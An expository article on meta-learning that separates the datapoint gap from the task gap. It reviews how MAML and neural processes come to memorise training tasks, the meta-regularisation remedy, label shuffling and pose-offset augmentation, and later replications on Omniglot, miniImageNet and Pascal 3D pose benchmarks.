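# Generalising within training tasks and generalising to novel tasks in meta-learning

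## Tasks, datapoints and the two kinds of generalisation

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Ordinary supervised learning handles each task separately. A network that tells cats from dogs needs thousands of labelled examples, and a network that tells cats from horses is trained from scratch. Training separately wastes effort when tasks are similar, and it fails when each task has only a handful of labelled examples. Researchers have worked on meta-learning since the 1980s. *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2013) traces its usual statistical form to Jonathan Baxter, who in 2000 described an environment of possible tasks from which the observed tasks are drawn at random.

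A model trained this way can generalise in two senses. It can predict correctly on new datapoints from its training tasks, or on a new task after seeing that task's few examples. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that a model may do the first but fail at the second. The paper focused on one of the causes, memorisation, in which the model solves its training tasks from the query input alone and ignores the accompanying examples.

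Handwriting makes a convenient example. Omniglot, a standard dataset in the field, holds 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character by 20 different people, according to Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Let each alphabet be one task: given a drawing, name the character. The Greek task then has its own drawings and its own 24 answers, and the Tibetan task has others. (Researchers usually build smaller tasks from a few characters picked at random, a choice that turns out to matter.)

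For each task, the model receives a support set, the few labelled examples it may learn from, such as one labelled drawing of every Greek letter. It then classifies a query set of further drawings of the same letters, and its score is its error on the query set. The Greek example is a 24-way one-shot task, meaning that it has 24 classes with one support example each. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) defines a task in general as a probability distribution over pairs of support and query sets, so each time the model is given the Greek task, it receives another pair sampled from the same distribution.

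Learning therefore happens on two levels. Inner learning uses a support set to produce a classifier for one alphabet. Outer training, or meta-training, adjusts the weights that all alphabets share so that inner learning works better on the query sets of many alphabets. The shared weights stay fixed after meta-training ends. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes a test in which the model is given a task kept out of meta-training, runs inner learning on the task's support set, and is then tested on the queries.

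### How a model learns from a support set

Methods differ mainly in the inner step. Here $\theta$ denotes the shared weights, $S$ a support set, $Q$ a query set, and $f_{\theta,S}$ the predictor that the weights and the support set produce together.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, uses plain gradient descent as its inner step. For task $i$ it starts from $\theta$ and takes one or a few steps downhill on the support loss:

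$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{S_i}(\theta)$$

The outer step then changes the starting point according to how well the adapted weights do on the queries:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The second gradient is taken through the first, so the update moves towards weights from which one short step on a few Greek drawings gives a good Greek classifier, and one short step on Tibetan drawings gives a good Tibetan one. It does not optimise the weights' average performance across alphabets before that step. Computing a gradient of a gradient takes a lot of computation, which a first-order version reduces by dropping the second-derivative term. The method is called "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent.

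Other learners leave the weights alone and summarise the support set. In the conditional neural process of Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, an encoder network $h$ turns each support example into a vector, the model averages the vectors, and a decoder network $g$ combines the average with a query input $x$ to give a prediction:

$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h(x_j, y_j), \qquad \text{prediction} = g(x, r)$$

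Training consists of showing the model a random part of a task's data and scoring its predictions for all of it. The average is still the typical way to combine the vectors, as in the definition that *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) gives. For Omniglot, Garnelo and colleagues averaged within each character class and then joined the class averages end to end. A nearest-centroid classifier goes further and replaces the decoder with a fixed comparison. It has a single network $e$ that maps drawings to points in a space. The centroid $c_k$ of class $k$ is the mean of that class's support points, and a query's probability of belonging to the class falls with its distance $d$ from the centroid:

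$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(e(x), c_k))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-d(e(x), c_{k'}))}$$

Snell and colleagues compared points by squared Euclidean distance, while Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Baseline*, used the cosine of the angle between them. A nearest-centroid classifier also has the advantage that it cannot ignore the support set, because it has no classes to choose from until that set supplies the centroids. A neural process, by contrast, can learn a decoder that disregards $r$.

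Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can do the inner step without a separate summary. The model's input is a sequence of support examples, each followed by its label, with a query at the end, and the network outputs a prediction for that query. Its attention layers compute the representation at each position as a weighted mix of information from other positions. The weights of the mix depend on the content, so the prediction can draw most heavily on the support examples that resemble the query. This process is called in-context learning, and it leaves the network's own weights unchanged. Meta-training for it can be explicit, using many such sequences, each from a different task. It can also be a by-product of other training, as when a language model that has learned to predict the next word of ordinary text picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The code does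 not separate the inner level from the outer one, and Hoppmann and Scholz, who class transformers with memory-based learners, treat the two stages as implicit.

### Three errors and two gaps

Suppose that meta-training used $n$ tasks with data distributions $D_1, \dots, D_n$, and let $\ell$ be the loss on a single prediction. For plain error rates, $\ell$ is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The training error is the average query loss on the very data that meta-training used:

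$$E_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q_i} \ell\big(f_{\theta,S_i}(x),\, y\big)$$

The error on fresh datapoints keeps the same tasks but lets each one supply new examples. The alphabets are old and the drawings are new:

$$E_{\text{fresh}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{S,\,(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\ell\big(f_{\theta,S}(x),\, y\big)\big]$$

The error on novel tasks averages over tasks $T$ outside the training set, which come from some source $P$:

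$$E_{\text{novel}} = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{S,\,(x,y)\sim D_T}\big[\ell\big(f_{\theta,S}(x),\, y\big)\big]$$

The model gets a support set in all three cases. A novel alphabet without one would be a guessing game.

Subtracting $E_{\text{fresh}}$ and adding it back splits the total shortfall in two:

$$E_{\text{novel}} - E_{\text{train}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{fresh}} - E_{\text{train}})}_{\text{datapoint gap}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{novel}} - E_{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{task gap}}$$

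The datapoint gap and the task gap add up to the total difference in error for any learner and any loss, and their sizes help diagnose why a learner generalises poorly. Suppose two learners, A and B, are both trained on 40 alphabets. Each misnames 2% of the query drawings in meta-training and 31% of those from novel alphabets, a difference of 29 points. Learner A misnames 6% of new drawings from its 40 alphabets, so its datapoint gap is 4 points and its task gap is 25. Learner B misnames 25% of such drawings, so its datapoint gap is 23 points and its task gap is 6. Learner B has fitted particular drawings, and more drawings of the same characters would probably help it. They would do little for Learner A, which already names most new drawings from its training alphabets correctly. Learner A needs more alphabets, or a training method that makes it depend more on the support set. Either gap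 can also be negative. The task gap, for instance, can be negative when the held-out alphabets happen to be easy.

The same split appears in federated learning, where many devices train one shared model while keeping their data local. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, distinguish an out-of-sample gap on the devices that took part in training from a "participation gap" between those devices and the rest. If each device is treated as a task, these are the datapoint gap and the task gap. Yuan and colleagues worked with a single global model and no support set, but they note that their scheme also applies to models fine-tuned for each device. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) combines both gaps in one equation.

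Yuan and colleagues also show that the task gap depends on how the devices' data differ. If all devices share one data distribution, the gap is zero by definition. When the researchers divided handwritten digits by writer, a clear gap appeared. When they instead gave each artificial device its own mix of digits, the gap almost disappeared, even though the mix varied more between these devices than between writers. This is because each artificial device still has digits in everybody's handwriting, while a new writer brings shapes that the model has not seen.

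Papers in this area use similar terms for different quantities. Pentina and Lampert call the three quantities the empirical multi-task risk, the expected multi-task risk and the transfer risk, and they derive separate error bounds for the two differences. Their empirical multi-task risk is measured on the examples the inner learner has just fitted, whereas $E_{\text{train}}$ above is measured on separate queries. Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, use "meta-generalization gap" for the whole difference between the training loss and the loss on new tasks. The "meta-generalization error" of Hoppmann and Scholz is the amount by which test loss exceeds training loss within novel tasks, minus the same amount for training tasks. Consider a learner that errs on 4% of support examples and 9% of fresh queries in its training tasks, and on 25% and 30% in novel ones. Its meta-generalization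 error is zero, but its task gap is 21 points.

### Holding out datapoints and holding out tasks

Measuring all three errors requires splitting the data twice. Yuan and colleagues suggest, for example, holding out 20% of the tasks and then 20% of the datapoints in each remaining task. For Omniglot, that would mean holding out ten alphabets and, in the other 40, four of the 20 drawings of each character.

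| Alphabets | Drawings of each character | Use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 training alphabets | 16 | Meta-training | $E_{\text{train}}$ |
| The same 40 | The other 4 | Testing only | $E_{\text{fresh}}$ |
| 10 held-out alphabets | All 20 | Testing only | $E_{\text{novel}}$ |

The two tests should match in everything except the novelty of the task. If the test on training alphabets is one-shot, one of a letter's four spare drawings serves as support and the other three as queries. The test on novel alphabets should then use one support drawing per letter too, because a larger support set in either test would change the error for reasons unrelated to novelty. Both tests should also have the same number of characters per task, since a 50-way task is harder than a 20-way one. Anyone who uses held-out scores to choose settings or a stopping point needs additional data for this, including additional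 tasks, because a score used to choose a model is no longer an unbiased test of it.

Most few-shot benchmarks are split by class or by datapoint, but not both. Snell and colleagues, following earlier practice, trained on 1,200 Omniglot characters plus rotated copies and tested on the remaining characters. Their accuracy of 98.8% on five-way one-shot tasks is therefore for characters the model had not seen. But they used all the drawings of the 1,200 training characters for training, so none were left to test the model on new drawings of those characters. A split by class alone gives $E_{\text{train}}$, $E_{\text{novel}}$ and the sum of the two gaps, but not the size of each gap. A split by datapoint alone gives $E_{\text{train}}$ and $E_{\text{fresh}}$ but does not test novel tasks.

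The missing measurement is easy to add. For miniImageNet, a benchmark of 100 classes of photographs, Setlur and colleagues found about 700 unused images per training class in ImageNet, the larger collection it was drawn from. For three other benchmarks they had no unused images, so they held out about a fifth of each training class's images.

The query loss in meta-training measures $E_{\text{train}}$, not $E_{\text{fresh}}$. The query drawings are new to inner learning, since they are never among the support drawings of the same round, but outer training uses the loss on them to update the weights. Finn and colleagues write that the test error on sampled tasks "serves as the training error of the meta-learning process". The same holds for nearest-centroid training, where each round picks support and query drawings at random from one pool, so a query in one round can be a support example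 in the next. Over thousands of rounds, the weights can come to fit the particular drawings in the pool. Measuring $E_{\text{fresh}}$ therefore requires drawings that were never used in an update.

Tasks are usually scarcer than datapoints, which makes $E_{\text{novel}}$ the noisiest of the three. Setlur and colleagues repeatedly compared two methods on random sets of 20 image classes, drawn from 120 unseen classes over which the methods' true accuracies differed by half a percentage point. The worse method came out ahead in 15% of the comparisons, even though each used 20,000 tasks built from its 20 classes. In ordinary image classification, with the same true difference and a random 100 test images per class, the worse method won 3% of the time. Building more tasks from the same 20 classes does not enlarge the sample of classes. By the same reasoning, ten held-out alphabets are a small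 sample, however many tasks are built from them.

### Novel tasks from the same source and from another

A task is novel if none of its data was used in meta-training, whether or not it comes from the same source as the training tasks. Setlur and colleagues call an evaluation in-distribution when training and test tasks are drawn independently from one task distribution, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Holding out some of the 50 alphabets at random gives test tasks from the same source as the training tasks, while training on alphabets and testing on photographs of birds changes the source. Jose and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a health application learns from one population of users and then serves another with a different distribution of health profiles.

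If training tasks and novel tasks come from the same source, adding training tasks covers that source better, and the task gap should shrink. If they come from different sources, the training tasks may never cover what the novel tasks require, however many are drawn.

Whether a benchmark's test tasks come from the same distribution as its training tasks depends on what counts as a task. The 100 classes of miniImageNet are split at random into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, so some researchers regard its training and test tasks as coming from the same distribution. Setlur and colleagues disagree because the random split is over classes, while the model trains on groups of five classes. The probabilities support their objection. A group of five drawn at random from all 100 classes has about a one in ten chance of falling wholly within a given 64, and a thousand such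 groups in a row would practically never do so. Training tasks confined to 64 classes therefore cannot be ordinary draws from a distribution that also produces the test tasks. This disagreement does not arise when whole tasks are divided at random, as with the alphabets, or with a handwriting benchmark in which Setlur and colleagues treat each of about 3,500 writers as a task.

The choice of unit also settles some borderline cases. If the tasks are groups of five characters, a new grouping of five familiar characters is not a novel task, since data from all five went into meta-training. If it is scored on new drawings, the result belongs with $E_{\text{fresh}}$. Newly sampled tasks from the training distribution may not be novel either. In a benchmark of shoe photographs, Setlur and colleagues defined each task by a pair of attributes from a list of 36, then sampled 1,000 training tasks and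 25,000 test tasks in the same way. Only 16 of the attribute pairs in the test tasks were missing from the training tasks, so test accuracy mostly reflects tasks on which the model had already trained.

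## Predicting the pose of unfamiliar objects

In the pose experiment of Yin and colleagues, each task is a single object, so it is clear which tasks are novel. The researchers took 65 three-dimensional models of aeroplanes, sofas, television monitors and other objects from the public Pascal 3D collection. They randomly chose 50 for meta-training and kept the other 15 for testing. A simulator rendered 100 small grey-scale pictures of each object, with the object turned to a random angle about the vertical axis in each picture. The model has to predict the angle from the picture.

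Each angle is measured from the object's canonical pose, which is its orientation at zero degrees. This pose can't be determined from a single picture of an unfamiliar object, but it can be inferred from the support set, which contains 15 pictures of the object, each labelled with its angle. For example, if a support picture of a new sofa is labelled 40° and the query shows the same sofa turned 30° further, the answer is 70°.

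### How a network can do without the support set

The network can learn a shortcut for the 50 training objects that doesn't require the support set. The objects look different from one another, so its early layers can learn to identify the one in the picture. Its weights can also store each object's canonical pose, which later layers compare with the picture to output the angle. This works in every round of meta-training because the same objects recur with the same canonical poses.

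Yin and colleagues tested two kinds of meta-learner, which learn the shortcut in different ways. In a conditional neural process, the decoder learns to give no weight to the average of the support examples. In MAML, the starting weights already predict the support angles correctly, so the support loss and its gradient are close to zero, and the inner step barely changes the weights.

The shortcut fails on a new sofa because the weights hold no canonical pose for it. If the network treats the sofa as the most similar training object, its prediction is off by the angle between the two objects' zero positions. The neural process cannot correct this error because training did not teach its decoder to use the support average. MAML is more likely to correct it because it still takes gradient steps on the new object's support set, although training did not prepare its starting weights for this adaptation.

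In the lecture *The Peculiar Optimization and Regularization Challenges in Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*, Finn, one of Yin's co-authors, describes two solutions to the same training tasks. The network can store the canonical poses in its weights, or it can estimate them from the support set without storing them. Both solutions fit the training data. Yin and colleagues found that training runs settled into one or the other, depending on the random starting point and the course of training, and that the memorising runs had lower training error. This would be expected if a stored pose is exact while a pose estimated from 15 pictures adds some error. Anyone who trained several networks and kept the one with the lowest training error would therefore tend to keep one that fails on new objects.

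### Memorisation as zero mutual information

The paper's formal definition uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $\hat y$ be the prediction for a query picture $x$. Complete memorisation means that

$$I(\hat y;\, S \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

The symbols after the bar stand for what is already known. Given the weights and the query image, the support set adds no information about the network's prediction.

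Memorisation in this sense does no harm on the training objects. It becomes a problem when the support set contains much information about the true answer $y$ that the picture and the weights lack, so that $I(y; S \mid x, \theta)$ is much larger than $I(\hat y; S \mid x, \theta)$. This happens with a new object, because only its support set shows which orientation counts as zero.

The result of applying the definition depends on which support sets one compares. All genuine support sets for a training object imply the same canonical pose, so a network that inferred the pose perfectly from the support set would give the same answer for each of them, as would a memorising network. The mutual information would be zero for both. To distinguish the two networks, one needs support sets that imply different poses. One could add 90° to every label in an object's support set and leave the query picture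 unchanged. This should shift the prediction by 90° if the network uses the support set, and leave it unchanged if the network has memorised the pose.

Memorising tasks differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network fits particular training pictures and shows a datapoint gap. A memorising network has fitted particular tasks, so it can have a large task gap even when its datapoint gap is small. Yin and colleagues compare it to a student who has learned every type of homework problem by heart, and who can answer new problems of those types without going to class but is lost when a new type comes up.

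A large task gap can also come from a failure other than memorisation. In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) describe learner overfitting, in which the model uses the support sets of its training tasks, but in a way that does not carry over to new tasks. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) distinguishes the two failures by whether the support set contributes to adaptation. Both produce the same pattern of errors on training and novel tasks, so a check like the 90° shift is needed to tell them apart.

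### Sine waves with a label for the task

The simplest version of the problem uses sine waves instead of images. Each task is a wave $y = A \sin(u)$ with its own amplitude $A$, and the model has to predict $y$ at a position $u$ from a few support points on the wave. Here, MAML and the neural process both infer the amplitude from the support points and generalise to new amplitudes.

Yin and colleagues then added an input that identifies the task. They trained the network on 20 amplitudes between 0.1 and 4, and gave it a code for the current amplitude along with $u$. With this code, the network can memorise the 20 amplitudes and ignore the support points. For the test, they drew amplitudes from the whole range and paired each with a random one of the 20 codes, so the code no longer identified the amplitude.

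The neural process had a mean squared error of 0.91 with five support points and 0.92 with ten, as one would expect of a model that ignores them. Always predicting a wave of middling amplitude would give an error of about 0.7, so the neural process did worse than a learner with neither the code nor the support points. It had learned to rely on the code, which was now misleading. The pose test is less severe in this respect, because a new object is unfamiliar but has no misleading label. MAML's error was 0.46 with five points and 0.13 with ten. Its gradient steps at test time evidently corrected much of the error caused by the misleading code, so MAML can memorise in training and still use the support set of a novel task.

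### Limiting what the picture and the weights can supply

The network can draw on the query picture, the shared weights and the support set to make a prediction. As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose meta-regularisation, which limits the information available from the picture or the weights while still training the network to predict accurately. The network then has to get the rest from the support set. They derived two versions of the method.

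One version restricts activations, the values that pass between layers. It places a noisy layer $z$ after the query picture, and the rest of the network sees only $z$. The aim is to make $I(\hat y; S \mid z, \theta)$ large. Once $z$ is fixed, the picture $x$ can be related to the prediction only by way of the support set, which shows the same object. The support set must therefore carry at least as much information about the prediction as the picture does:

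$$I(\hat y; S \mid z, \theta) \;\ge\; I(\hat y; x \mid z, \theta)$$

The chain rule for mutual information expands the right-hand side:

$$I(\hat y; x \mid z, \theta) = I(\hat y; x \mid \theta) - I(x; z \mid \theta) + I(x; z \mid \hat y, \theta) \;\ge\; I(\hat y; x \mid \theta) - I(x; z \mid \theta)$$

The last step drops a term that cannot be negative. Training for accuracy already keeps $I(\hat y; x \mid \theta)$ high, since a prediction unrelated to the picture would be a poor one. What remains is to make $I(x; z \mid \theta)$ small, which means letting the layer carry little information about the picture. That quantity is hard to compute, but it is never larger than the average Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the layer's output and a fixed reference distribution $r$. The model therefore minimises

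$$\text{query loss} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, \theta)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The other version restricts the weights. Each penalised weight becomes a normal distribution with a learned mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network samples a value from it when it makes a prediction. The penalty is the divergence of these distributions from a standard normal, which is an upper limit on the information about the training tasks that the weights can hold. For one weight it comes to

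$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is pure noise and adds no penalty. One with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 holds a fairly definite value and adds a penalty of about 3.3 bits. Storing 50 canonical poses takes many definite values, so memorising them incurs a large penalty.

The penalty applies only to the weights that turn a picture into features, which do not adapt to the support set. It does not apply to the weights that MAML adjusts in its inner step, or that a neural process uses to encode the support examples. The penalty therefore limits how complex a function the network can apply to the picture alone, without reducing its capacity to learn from the support set. The paper also connects the penalty to a PAC-Bayes bound, a kind of guarantee about error on unseen tasks.

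Choosing $\beta$ involves a trade-off. If $\beta$ is very low, the network can still store the canonical poses, but if it is very high, the weights turn to noise and the network loses general skills needed for any object, such as estimating how far a shape has turned between two pictures. Yin and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a knob that sets how much the model relies on the support set and how much on what it learned before.

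Restricting the activations was unreliable on the pose problem, because the network could still memorise, depending on the learning rate. The proposed explanation is that the early layers can recognise the object, look up its pose and work out the angle, then pass only the answer through $z$. Picking out one of 36 ten-degree sectors takes just over five bits, so the penalty is very small. This does not avoid a penalty on the weights, because the function that produces the answer is still complicated. With the weights penalised, training reached the adapting solution at every learning rate tried, and lower training loss now went with lower error on new objects.

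### Errors on the 15 new objects

On the sine waves, penalising the weights cut MAML's error to 0.16 with five support points and 0.06 with ten. It cut the neural process's error to 0.11 and 0.09 respectively. Penalising the activations instead worked about equally well on the sine waves. For the poses, the researchers rescaled the full circle to a 0 to 10 scale and measured squared error on that scale. The right-hand column below converts the square root of each error back to degrees.

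| Method | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 | 84° |
| MAML, meta-regularised weights | 2.26 | 54° |
| Neural process | 8.48 | 105° |
| Neural process, weight decay | 6.86 | 94° |
| Neural process, noise and penalty on all weights | 7.73 | 100° |
| Neural process, meta-regularised weights | 2.89 | 61° |
| Joint training, then fine-tuning | 7.33 | 97° |
| Joint training with weight decay, then fine-tuning | 6.16 | 89° |

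If the angles are spread evenly, always answering 5 would give a mean squared error of about 8.3. The plain neural process did no better on new objects, even though it was given support pictures. Meta-regularisation cut its error by about two thirds and MAML's by more than half. Fine-tuning, which trains one network on all the training objects and then adjusts it to the new object's support set, did little better than always answering 5.

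Weight decay, the standard defence against overfitting, penalises large weights. It helped the neural process only slightly. One reason is that small weights can still be precise enough to store a pose. Another is that weight decay applies to every weight, including those that process the support set, so it hinders adaptation as well as memorisation. Bayes-by-Backprop (the row with noise and a penalty on all weights) also failed. Like the successful version, it makes the weights random and penalises the information in them, but the successful version differs in which weights it penalises.

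### New pictures of old objects

Yin and colleagues infer that a memorising network does well on new pictures of its training objects, but they did not measure this in the pose experiment. They do not report setting aside any of the 100 pictures of each object, so the experiment gives $E_{\text{train}}$ and $E_{\text{novel}}$ but not $E_{\text{fresh}}$. In principle, a network that had learned 5,000 individual pictures by rote could have produced the same two results.

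I think the inference is safe all the same, for a rather unexciting reason.

Pictures of the same object differ only in angle. With 100 random angles round the circle, a new picture is on average about two degrees from one in the training set, so even a network that had only memorised the training pictures would probably pass a test on new pictures of the same objects. The size of the task gap is still unknown for both the plain and the regularised networks.

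### Replications and rival remedies

Two groups later repeated the experiment with 50 training objects and 15 new ones. Rajendran and colleagues extended the original code in 2020, and Gao, Ziesche and colleagues (2022) ran their own comparison in *What Matters For Meta-Learning Vision Regression Tasks?*. The table gives mean squared errors on new objects. The meta-regularised versions penalise the weights.

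| Method | Original, 2019 | Replication, 2020 | Replication, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 | 3.74 | 1.69 |
| MAML, meta-regularised | 2.26 | 2.41 | 1.90 |
| Neural process | 8.48 | not rerun | 5.28 |
| Neural process, meta-regularised | 2.89 | not rerun | 2.96 |

Meta-regularisation's benefit to the neural process held up, but its benefit to MAML held up less well. Rajendran and colleagues had trouble reproducing the figure of 2.26, even with settings that the original researchers suggested by email, although they came close at 2.41. The baseline changed much more. The original MAML had used weight decay, which made it underfit, and its error fell from 5.39 to 3.74 when weight decay was switched off. That alone removes more than half of the advantage that meta-regularisation had seemed to give. In the 2022 replication, plain MAML did slightly better than the meta-regularised version.

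In 2020, Rajendran and colleagues also measured an error of 2.8 with $\beta$ set to zero, which keeps the random weights but removes the penalty on information. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.73, so the difference from 2.41 could be chance. Much of MAML's improvement may therefore come from noise in the weights, or from some other difference between the two implementations, rather than from the penalty that the derivation justifies.

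Rajendran and colleagues changed the tasks instead. In each round they added one random offset to all of an object's angles, in both the support set and the query set. The same picture then has different correct answers in different rounds, and only the support set shows which offset applies. This makes the tasks mutually exclusive, as shuffling the labels does in image classification. For MAML they drew the offset from four values, equivalent to 0°, 9°, 18° and 27°, so the model needs two bits of information from the support set that are not in the picture. MAML underfit when the offsets were drawn from the whole circle.

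Offsets reduced MAML's error from 3.74 to 2.34 and the neural process's from 8.48 to 2.51. Adding the information penalty to the neural process as well did not reduce its error further. Combining offsets with random weights and no penalty gave the lowest error, 1.61. Gao and colleagues also found offsets more effective than the penalty, with errors of 1.02 for MAML and 1.98 for the neural process. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) proposes another remedy. During the inner step, it deletes the weights that carry the most memorised information, which forces the remaining weights to refit to the support set.

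Gao and colleagues had more basic objections to the benchmark. Squared error does not account for angles wrapping round. If the true angle is 0°, a prediction of 359° is almost perfect, but it is penalised more than a prediction of 180°. They also argue that 50 objects are too few to establish which algorithm is better, since every method they tried was still off by more than 30°. The benchmark has remained in use. *Neuromodulated Meta-Learning* (2024) uses the same division into 50 and 15 objects, with meta-regularised MAML among its baselines.

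Gao and colleagues built a larger dataset, with 1,350 training objects from 27 categories, and used a loss that treats 0° and 360° as the same angle. The ranking of the two learners reversed, with MAML off by 25° and a neural process by 15° on new objects from familiar categories. The weight penalty reduced both errors to about 13°. But it raised the error of a neural process already trained with varied pictures and label offsets from 7.7° to 10.5°. The penalty also needed careful tuning, with a $\beta$ a thousand times smaller than on the original benchmark.

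With no augmentation or penalty, the neural process's error on new objects fell from 30° after training on 270 objects to 19° after 810 and 15° after all 1,350. Gao and colleagues attribute the large error on the smallest set to memorisation of the training tasks. That fits the account of memorisation as storage, since each extra object adds another canonical pose for the weights to store, while the method of reading a pose from the support set stays the same.

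## Classifying images with fixed and shuffled labels

The offsets that Rajendran and colleagues added to the pose angles imitate a routine step in few-shot image classification. To build a five-way task, researchers pick five classes at random and number them from 1 to 5, and the network has to predict the number. They draw a new numbering for every task, so the same Omniglot character may be class 3 in one task and class 1 in the next. *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017), which uses tasks similar to those in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016), explains that without shuffling, the model would slowly store the links between characters and labels in its weights.

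Shuffling the labels makes the tasks mutually exclusive. If one task labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and another does the reverse, no single function of the picture can solve both. With random labels, every label is equally likely to be correct for a given picture, so a network that doesn't use the support set averages only $1/N$ accuracy in an $N$-way task, which is 20% with five classes and 5% with 20.

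### When each class keeps one label

Yin and colleagues removed the label shuffling from two standard benchmarks. They gave each of 1,200 Omniglot training characters a permanent label from 1 to 20, with 60 characters per label. Each task then used one random character for each label. This can produce more than $10^{35}$ tasks, yet one ordinary classifier with 20 outputs solves them all once it has learned which 60 characters go with each output. They divided the 64 miniImageNet training classes among five labels in the same way.

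The shortcut fails on a novel character, as it does on a new sofa, because only the support set shows the right answer. The table gives the accuracy of MAML with and without meta-regularisation of the weights, which is the penalty on stored information used in the pose experiment. The figures before adaptation are for training tasks.

| Fixed-label benchmark | Chance | MAML before adaptation | MAML on novel tasks | Meta-regularised, before adaptation | Meta-regularised, novel tasks |
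|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 5% | 99.2% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 5% | 45.1% | 50.7% | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 20% | 99.4% | 26.3% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 20% | 21.0% | 41.6% | 20.2% | 53.8% |

On one-shot Omniglot, plain MAML was almost perfect on its training tasks and close to chance on novel ones. Meta-regularisation raised its accuracy on novel tasks more than tenfold. An earlier regulariser, TAML, pushes the network's output before adaptation towards an even spread over the labels. It helped little, reaching only 9.6% accuracy on novel tasks.

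On one-shot miniImageNet tasks, meta-regularisation raised MAML's accuracy from well below that of a nearest-neighbour baseline, which scored 41.1%, to only slightly above it. With the usual shuffled labels, where the penalty was unnecessary, a small penalty still slightly improved MAML on 20-way one-shot Omniglot.

### Accuracy before adaptation

Both versions of MAML came close to 100% on their training tasks after adaptation, so the usual training score does not distinguish them, but accuracy before adaptation does. To measure this, one skips the inner step and scores the starting weights $\theta$ directly on the query sets of training tasks. In one-shot Omniglot, plain MAML already had 99.2% accuracy before adaptation, so the support set could add at most 0.8 points. The meta-regularised version started at 5.0% and gained about 95 points from adaptation.

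The check takes little compute and needs no held-out tasks, and it can also reveal differences between training runs. For 20-way five-shot Omniglot, MAML's average accuracy before adaptation was 45.1%, with a standard deviation of 38.9 points. Evidently, only some runs had memorised the labels. Accuracy on novel tasks also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points.

High accuracy before adaptation is a sign of memorisation, but a model with low accuracy at that stage can still do poorly on novel tasks. In five-way five-shot miniImageNet, plain MAML scored 21.0% before adaptation, close to the 20% expected by chance. On novel tasks, it still scored 12 points below the meta-regularised version and 8 points below ordinary fine-tuning.

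Two faults could produce this result. The network may use the support set in a way that works only for the training classes, or it may still have memorised the labels in a form that appears only after a gradient step. In the second case, almost any support set could push the weights towards the same fixed classifier, because the labels never change. Permuting the labels in a training task's support set would distinguish the two, much as the 90° shift does for poses.

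With shuffled labels the check is uninformative. The starting weights must score near chance whether or not the learner will cope with new classes.

### Conflicting results with fixed labels

Other researchers have found much less damage from fixed labels. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* follows the set-up of Yin and colleagues but reports 87.4% for plain MAML on novel 20-way one-shot Omniglot tasks, compared with their 7.8%. Meta-regularisation added only 2 points. On one-shot miniImageNet, plain MAML scored 32.9% and the meta-regularised version 35.0%.

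Rajendran and colleagues used easier five-way Omniglot tasks and obtained 98.1% accuracy with fixed labels. They tested each network on validation characters every 1,000 steps and kept the best version. Keeping the best version matters because accuracy can fall later in training. In *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) trained MAML on fixed-label Omniglot, and accuracy on validation characters rose and then fell as the network memorised its training tasks. Their final accuracy on 20-way one-shot tasks was 22.5%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

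If a network first learns to use the support set and memorises later, its accuracy on novel tasks depends on when training stops, so different stopping times may explain part of the disagreement. Fixed labels make memorisation possible, but whether it happens also depends on the details of training, and the drop to 7.8% is an extreme case.

### Turning one task into many

Rajendran and colleagues treat label shuffling as an example of a wider technique they call meta-augmentation. Ordinary data augmentation turns one example into several, for instance by rotating a picture of a dog and keeping the label "dog". Meta-augmentation keeps the picture and changes the label to create several tasks from one. As with the pose offsets, the change is the same throughout a task's support and query sets.

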